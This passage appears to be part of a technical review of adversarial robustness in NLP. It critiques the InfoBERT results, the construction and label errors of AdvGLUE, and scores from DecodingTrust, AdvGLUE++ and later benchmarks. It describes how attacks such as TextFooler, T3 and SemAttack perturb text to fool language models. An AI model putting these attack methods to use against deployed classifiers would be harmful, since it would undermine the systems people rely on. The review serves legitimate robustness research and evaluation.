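The three-point gain for RoBERTa on benign training data is less impressive when broken down by round. Accuracy fell from 49.2% to 47.3% on the first round, which people wrote to fool BERT. It rose on the other two, from 27.6% to 31.2% and from 24.8% to 31.1%. Both new scores are still below the 33% expected from guessing, so InfoBERT made the model less consistently wrong but not necessarily better at inference.

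Models trained on adversarial data score well above chance. InfoBERT with FreeLB reached 58.3%, compared with 57.1% for SMART and 57.0% for ALUM. Its lead over SMART is about 38 of the 3,200 test examples. Wang and colleagues report a single score for each setting, so readers cannot tell how much the scores vary between training runs.

For the TextFooler tests, they altered 1,000 examples each from SNLI and MultiNLI, using plain BERT and plain RoBERTa as the targets, and then gave the same altered texts to every model. These are the SNLI results:

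| Model under test | Texts made against | Plain | InfoBERT | FreeLB | InfoBERT with FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT | 0.0 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 50.8 |
| BERT | RoBERTa | 44.9 | 45.4 | 50.5 | 52.6 |
| RoBERTa | RoBERTa | 19.4 | 42.5 | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| RoBERTa | BERT | 56.6 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 62.3 |

Plain BERT scores zero by construction, as it does on the first round of ANLI. Almost any change to the model would raise that score, perhaps even retraining it from a different random start, and the paper has no control for this. The comparison is fairer in the rows where the texts were made against the other model. In those rows, InfoBERT alone adds only 0.5 points for BERT and 3.2 for RoBERTa. FreeLB alone does better than InfoBERT alone in three of the four rows.

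TextFooler also never attacked the InfoBERT models, so these scores measure resistance to transferred examples. An attacker who could query an InfoBERT model would look for words that fool that model.

The question-answering result is the strongest in the paper. With RoBERTa trained only on ordinary SQuAD, InfoBERT raised F1 on AddSent from 72.9% to 78.5% and on AddOneSent from 80.6% to 84.6%, while benign F1 stayed at 93.5%. FreeLB reached 76.3% and 82.3%. The AddSent examples predate RoBERTa, so they weren't selected to fool it. However, the plot Wang and colleagues use to illustrate the choice of $\beta$ shows F1 on adversarial questions, so they may have tuned the setting on the test data.

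They also expected InfoBERT to work best when combined with adversarial training, and it did against TextFooler and on ANLI with adversarial training data. But adding FreeLB lowered InfoBERT's AddSent score from 78.5% to 78.0% and didn't help on ANLI when the training data were benign.

InfoBERT's practical advantage is faster training. Without FreeLB, it took a third to a half less time to train than FreeLB on NLI, and about half as long as adversarial training on question answering. Combining it with FreeLB removes that saving.

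### Which part does the work

Wang and colleagues trained BERT with each added term separately and reported ANLI accuracies of 27.7% for the bottleneck penalty, 28.0% for the anchored words and 29.2% for both, compared with 26.5% for plain BERT. These figures seem to mix two sets of examples, the development set, used for choosing between models, and the test set. The mismatch shows up when the same four models appear in the paper's main results:

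| BERT, benign training data | Ablation | Main results, development | Main results, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 26.5 | 26.6 | 26.5 |
| InfoBERT | 29.2 | 29.2 | 28.7 |
| FreeLB | 27.7 | 28.3 | 27.4 |
| InfoBERT with FreeLB | 30.9 | 30.9 | 28.2 |

In the ablation, the plain model's score matches its test-set result in the main results, both InfoBERT scores match the development-set results, and FreeLB's score matches neither. This most affects the comparison with FreeLB, where adding InfoBERT gains 3.2 points in the ablation but 0.8 on the test set. The scores for each term alone have no counterpart in the main results, so the terms' separate contributions remain unclear.

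Another ablation compared two ways of estimating the bottleneck term. The Gaussian assumption gave 27.7% on ANLI. Training an extra network to learn $p(t\mid x)$ gave 27.1% and cut benign accuracy on MultiNLI from 86.7% to 83.1%. For RoBERTa trained on benign data, applying the penalty to word embeddings gave almost the same result as applying it to the sentence summary (33.9% against 33.8%). The gap was larger with adversarial data (56.2% against 55.1%).

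### When other groups attacked InfoBERT

Later comparisons ran the attack afresh on each defended model, which the original paper did not do. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared ten existing defences on AG News (news stories sorted by topic) and IMDB (film reviews). They limited the attacker to 50 synonyms per word and to changing 30% of the words in a news story or 10% in a review. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) used the same two datasets. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), a different group from InfoBERT's, attacked the complete test sets of six smaller datasets in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*. The table gives percentage accuracy under TextFooler.

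| Source | Dataset | Plain BERT | InfoBERT | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AG News | 19.1 | 31.8 | 31.6 |
| Li and colleagues | IMDB | 10.3 | 19.2 | 29.4 |
| *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* | AG News | not given | 47.5 | 49.9 |
| *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* | IMDB | not given | 25.3 | 28.9 |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | SST2, film reviews | 6.3 | 8.3 | 10.8 |
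| Wang and colleagues (2025) | MR, film reviews | 5.4 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | CR, product reviews | 4.0 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | SUBJ, fact or opinion | 25.3 | 35.7 | 44.4 |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | MRPC, paraphrases | 2.3 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | SICK, sentence pairs | 20.8 | 27.0 | 28.1 |

InfoBERT beat plain BERT in all eight comparisons between them, but the gain is small compared with the damage the attack still does. FreeLB did better than InfoBERT in eight of the ten rows, and in one of the other two it trailed by only 0.2 points. InfoBERT preserves benign accuracy well. On the six smaller datasets, it scored above plain BERT or at most 0.2 points below it.

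InfoBERT's scores on AG News differ by almost 16 points between the two papers that report them, so scores are comparable only within a paper. The gap is even larger for PGD, a plain adversarial training method. It scored 24.8% in Li and colleagues' tests and 59.0% in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022), which set different limits on the attacker.

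Li and colleagues also improved FreeLB by removing the limit on the size of its perturbations and letting it take more steps. This version, FreeLB++, scored 51.5% on AG News and 45.3% on IMDB, far higher than InfoBERT. They were testing their own method, but the results suggest that FreeLB's usual settings were too restrictive and that Wang and colleagues had compared InfoBERT with a weak version of adversarial training.

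More recent defences have beaten InfoBERT by larger margins. The 2025 method from Yang Wang's group removes the strongest shared direction from each sentence's final word representations and needs no adversarial training. It scored 30.4% on SST2 and 67.9% on SUBJ, compared with InfoBERT's 8.3% and 35.7%. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also beat InfoBERT and three other baselines on three datasets.

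*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) lists InfoBERT at 19.0% on IMDB, which seems to be Li and colleagues' 19.2% after rounding rather than a new result. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, left InfoBERT out of their benchmark of defences but included FreeLB. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still uses FreeLB as a baseline. Wang and Lin link the limited success of FreeLB and similar methods to the possibility that a shifted embedding may not resemble anything an attacker could write. InfoBERT's word selection has the same limitation because it also relies on shifts in the embeddings.

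## Checking both methods on AdvGLUE and DecodingTrust

By 2021, InfoBERT, FreeLB, SMART and ALUM had all performed well as defences in published tests, but those tests used different attacks. SMART and ALUM were tested mainly on examples written by people, such as those in ANLI, while InfoBERT was also tested against TextFooler. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced a common test, AdvGLUE, to measure the progress of such methods. Five of InfoBERT's seven authors worked on it, including Boxin Wang and Bo Li.

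### Building AdvGLUE

GLUE is a collection of language tasks that researchers used for comparing models in BERT's time. AdvGLUE has adversarial versions of five of them. In SST-2, a model decides whether a film review is positive or negative, and in QQP, it decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. MNLI (also called MultiNLI), RTE and QNLI are NLI tasks. In QNLI, which is based on SQuAD, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

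Wang and colleagues used 14 attacks. Five replace words: TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK (where BERT proposes replacements that fit the context), SememePSO (which takes them from a database of word meanings) and the group's own CompAttack. Another five, including T3, change whole sentences. The last four are sets of examples that people wrote directly or through templates, including ANLI and the AddSent and AddOneSent examples.

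Unlike in its original paper, T3 here rewrites the input sentence instead of adding a new one, and any wrong label counts as a success. It perturbs the root of the sentence's tree, as T3(SENT) does. One MNLI example paired "Jobs has never really let this idea go" with "Jobs never held onto an idea for long". When T3 changed "has" to "had" in the first sentence, the answer flipped from contradiction to entailment.

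The group ran each automatic attack against three surrogate models (BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models) and kept only the examples that fooled all three. They then discarded word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed, and kept the sentence-level examples that were closest to the original by an automatic score.

Crowdworkers checked the remaining examples. To qualify, a worker had to label at least 85% of a practice batch correctly. Five workers labelled each example, which was kept only if at least four agreed on the original label.

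The finished test set has 4,978 examples, which the group keeps hidden. About a third of them (1,760) were not put through these filters. They came from the human-written sets or from attacks that add irrelevant text, such as a random web address, and the group already considered them valid.

### T3 before and after filtering

T3 had the highest raw success rate on every task except QQP. The table compares its success rates, in per cent, with the best result among the other seven filtered attacks.

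| Task | T3, raw | T3, after filtering | Best other attack, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.69 | 10.45 | 8.97 (TextFooler) |
| QNLI | 96.41 | 7.59 | 5.87 (TextBugger) |
| RTE | 92.39 | 7.05 | 10.03 (TextBugger) |
| MNLI | 91.23 | 3.41 | 8.94 (TextBugger) |
| QQP | 48.20 | 1.47 | 5.87 (TextBugger) |

Filtering removed at least 89% of T3's successes on every task, but it removed a similar share of the other strong attacks' successes. T3 still came first on SST-2 and QNLI. Wang and colleagues call TextBugger the most effective attack across tasks, but that is true only of the other three tasks.

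T3's surviving examples are less clear to people than TextBugger's. On SST-2, a randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority on 78% of T3's examples and 91% of TextBugger's. Every example needed at least four matching votes out of five to be kept, so a figure near 80% suggests that most of T3's barely met that threshold.

T3's settings may partly explain why it succeeded so often before filtering. The group set the constant $c$ to 10,000 and the required lead $\kappa$ to 0, so the search weights changing the label far more heavily than staying close to the original.

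### How many attacks are really invalid

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues state that around 90% of the adversarial examples either change the original meaning or mislead human annotators too. Their own breakdown doesn't support this. It covers only the five word-level attacks, and on SST-2 it works out as follows for every 100 successful attacks:

| Outcome | Examples |
|---|---|
| Failed to fool all three surrogates | 62 |
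| Changed too many words | 16 |
| Fewer than four annotators agreed | 8 |
| Annotators agreed on a different label | 4 |
| Kept | 10 |

An example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may be valid, but it is less useful for a benchmark that has to work on many models. People saw only 22 of the 100 examples and rejected 12 of them. Across the five tasks, they rejected between 53% and 71% of the examples they saw.

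Even those figures may be too high for the attacks' raw output. If an edit changes the correct answer, good models will all change their answers, and the transfer filter will count this as a success against all three. The filter therefore favours some of the invalid examples it should remove.

The four-vote rule would also reject some ordinary text. Qualified workers averaged 80.4% accuracy on unaltered MNLI examples, so if their mistakes were independent, about a quarter of those examples would fail the rule. No similar breakdown exists for T3, so the share of its output that people found invalid is unknown.

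Some examples still have wrong labels. One QQP example in the paper originally paired "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" with the same question about the age of 24. The attack changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?", so the two questions now mean the same thing. The benchmark still labels them "not equivalent", so a model that notices the change and answers "equivalent" is marked wrong. In another pair, an attack replaced "influenced" with "infected" in a question about people who "influenced your life the most", but the label is still "equivalent".

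### InfoBERT falls behind plain RoBERTa

InfoBERT averaged 46.04% on AdvGLUE, about four points below RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows percentage accuracy, and all its models use the large version of RoBERTa.

| Task | Plain | InfoBERT | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.52 | 47.61 | 61.69 | 50.92 |
| QQP | 57.11 | 49.29 | 42.18 | 64.22 |
| RTE | 45.39 | 39.47 | 62.17 | 70.39 |
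| QNLI | 52.48 | 54.86 | 62.29 | 52.17 |
| MNLI, matched | 50.78 | 50.39 | 31.59 | 45.56 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 39.62 | 41.26 | 27.60 | 36.07 |
| Average | 50.21 | 46.04 | 50.47 | 53.71 |

The average counts MNLI once and includes an F1 score for QQP. "Mismatched" MNLI examples come from genres absent from the training data. InfoBERT did slightly better than plain RoBERTa on these examples and on QNLI, and it was the best of the three defences on both halves of MNLI. It fell furthest behind RoBERTa on SST-2, by almost 11 points.

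More surprisingly, InfoBERT scored within 1.6 points of plain RoBERTa on all five word-level attacks, even though its training objective focuses on individual words. It scored 5.9 points below RoBERTa on attacks that rewrite sentences, the group that includes T3, and 10.4 points below on attacks that add irrelevant text.

Its clearest gain was on human-designed tests of numerical reasoning, where accuracy rose from 28.35% to 42.27%. It also did better on the AddSent and AddOneSent examples (43.86% against 35.09%), which fits its strong question-answering results in the original paper. There were only 57 of these examples, however, so the gain amounts to five more correct answers.

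AdvGLUE also includes a control that the original TextFooler tests lacked. The plain RoBERTa in the table was fine-tuned from a different random start than the surrogates. It correctly classified 56.54% of the TextFooler examples, all of which had fooled the surrogate RoBERTa, so retraining alone can undo many of these attacks. InfoBERT scored slightly lower, at 55.47%.

The group gave InfoBERT a favourable test, though poor tuning could still explain its weak result. Nobody had run it on GLUE before, so they tried various settings and reported the best accuracy on the benign development set and on the AdvGLUE test set. Choosing settings by test score tends to inflate the result. They also searched for good settings for SMART and FreeLB. For InfoBERT, they report only the batch size and learning rate, not the strengths of its two added terms or how many settings they tried.

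InfoBERT did unusually badly on RTE, which has only 2,490 training examples. Its benign accuracy there was 74.01%, compared with 86.60% for plain RoBERTa. This gap accounts for its entire deficit in average benign accuracy but doesn't explain its lower robust accuracy. Without RTE, InfoBERT would still trail plain RoBERTa by 3.7 points on AdvGLUE.

Wang and colleagues also discuss the objection that, because the benchmark's examples are ones BERT and RoBERTa got wrong, another model could score well simply by making different mistakes. They point to ELECTRA, which was pre-trained differently and averaged 41.69%, below RoBERTa itself. This shows that the examples transfer, at least among models of that generation.

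### From fine-tuned classifiers to chat models

Two years later, *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied AdvGLUE to the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Boxin Wang and Bo Li were again among the lead authors. Their coauthors included Hengzhi Pei, who had worked on T3, Chejian Xu, who had worked on AdvGLUE, and Yu Cheng, who had worked on both InfoBERT and AdvGLUE.

The models in the 2021 tests had each learned a task from thousands of labelled examples, whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got only a prompt that described the task and listed the permitted answers. DecodingTrust also had a much wider scope, covering eight perspectives: adversarial robustness, toxicity, stereotype bias, robustness to unfamiliar styles and topics, robustness to misleading demonstrations in the prompt, privacy, machine ethics and fairness.

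With their best prompts, GPT-4 scored 78.41% on AdvGLUE and GPT-3.5 scored 67.37%. The best earlier model on the public leaderboard scored 65.77%. That model was more accurate than GPT-4 on benign text (92.66% against 88.32%) but lost 27 points under attack, while GPT-4 lost 10. Part of GPT-4's lead may come from how much it differs from the BERT-type models that the attackers used as surrogates.

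Warning the models about typos and odd synonyms raised GPT-4's score by only 0.2 points and lowered GPT-3.5's by 3.3. With the warning, GPT-3.5 gave an answer outside the permitted list almost 10% of the time. It often replied that the sentence was nonsensical or unclear, which is a reasonable response to some of these texts but counts as an error.

T3's examples fooled GPT-4 22.62% of the time and GPT-3.5 31.92% of the time. For both models, this was the lowest rate among the five sentence-level attacks. These figures overstate the attack's effect, because they appear to include texts the model would have got wrong anyway. GPT-4 misclassified about 12% of the unaltered texts.

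### AdvGLUE++ and T3's successor

The group then made about 42,000 new examples, called AdvGLUE++, using open chat models as surrogates: Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. Since these models don't have a separate classification layer, the attacks worked on the probability that the model would write each label. Accuracy fell sharply:

| Examples | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 78.18 | 67.37 |
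| AdvGLUE++, made with Alpaca | 55.64 | 49.23 |
| AdvGLUE++, made with Vicuna | 58.99 | 50.42 |
| AdvGLUE++, made with StableVicuna | 63.34 | 59.73 |

The 78.18% for GPT-4 is its score with the basic prompt, which the group also used for AdvGLUE++.

T3 is not part of AdvGLUE++, which uses only five word-level attacks: TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO and SemAttack. AdvGLUE also uses the first four, but its fifth word-level attack is CompAttack. CompAttack and SemAttack seem to be the same method under two names, since they minimise the same loss and draw replacement words from the same three sources. DecodingTrust's results on the original AdvGLUE test set also list SemAttack where the AdvGLUE paper has CompAttack.

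AdvGLUE++ therefore still uses T3's loss function, but not its tree autoencoder. The AdvGLUE paper credits CompAttack's objective to T3 and to an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner. SemAttack uses this objective to perturb the embeddings of the original words, then replaces each word with the nearest candidate from a short list of typos, dictionary synonyms and words that BERT treats as similar in that context. For "experienced", the list contains "encountered" when the word is a verb and "skilled" when it is an adjective.

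SemAttack's edits also mislead human readers less. In its original tests, SemAttack made a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews give the attacker's chosen wrong rating 93.8% of the time, while human accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.9%. T3's added sentences caused a much larger drop in human accuracy, although people in the SemAttack study chose between just two labels.

In AdvGLUE++, SemAttack was the most effective attack with Alpaca or StableVicuna as the surrogate, and TextFooler was with Vicuna. But Wang and colleagues don't describe any human check of the new examples, which is a serious gap because annotators rejected many of the examples generated for AdvGLUE.

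On QQP, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 92.18% on AdvGLUE to 23.14% on the examples made with Alpaca. With only two possible answers, guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4 might share Alpaca's weaknesses on this task, but many of the edits may also have changed the correct answer, since replacing one word is often enough to make two matching questions different.

### Scores for newer models

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, reviewed six years of papers from a workshop on trustworthy language processing, using categories drawn partly from DecodingTrust. They found that adversarial research had shifted from perturbing a model's input to using the model to help build attacks. AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ are still used, however. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), for example, uses AdvGLUE++ to test whether compressing a model makes it less robust.

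The broadest recent results are in *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), which tested 121 models on safety, security and privacy. Its adversarial-robustness score is the average of a model's AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ scores.

| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 85.4 | 68.9 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5 | 79.2 | 64.0 | 71.6 |
| Claude-4.5 | 72.1 | 51.1 | 61.6 |

The open-weight model Gemma4-31B had a combined score of 75.2, higher than GPT-5's. Both halves of the score come from adversarial text, although Deniz and colleagues at one point describe AdvGLUE as "clean conditions".

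A version of Llama3.1-8B trained to imitate the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6, while the original scored 56.9. Deniz and colleagues conclude that this kind of training leaves a model brittle, so that small changes to the input flip its answers. But random guessing on these tasks would get a third to a half of the answers right, so a score near zero more likely means that the model often failed to give any permitted answer.

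GPT-5's scores are very close to GPT-4's from 2023, although the test sets differ. The first version of the platform, described in *aiXamine* (2025), used 576 AdvGLUE prompts, some of them made with T3, whereas DecodingTrust used the full hidden test set. Outsiders can download only AdvGLUE's development set, which has been public since 2021. Newer models may have seen it in training, but that would raise their scores. Faulty labels are a likelier reason for the lack of progress, especially on AdvGLUE++, because a model that understands the text better loses points wherever an edit has changed the correct answer but the label hasn't been updated.
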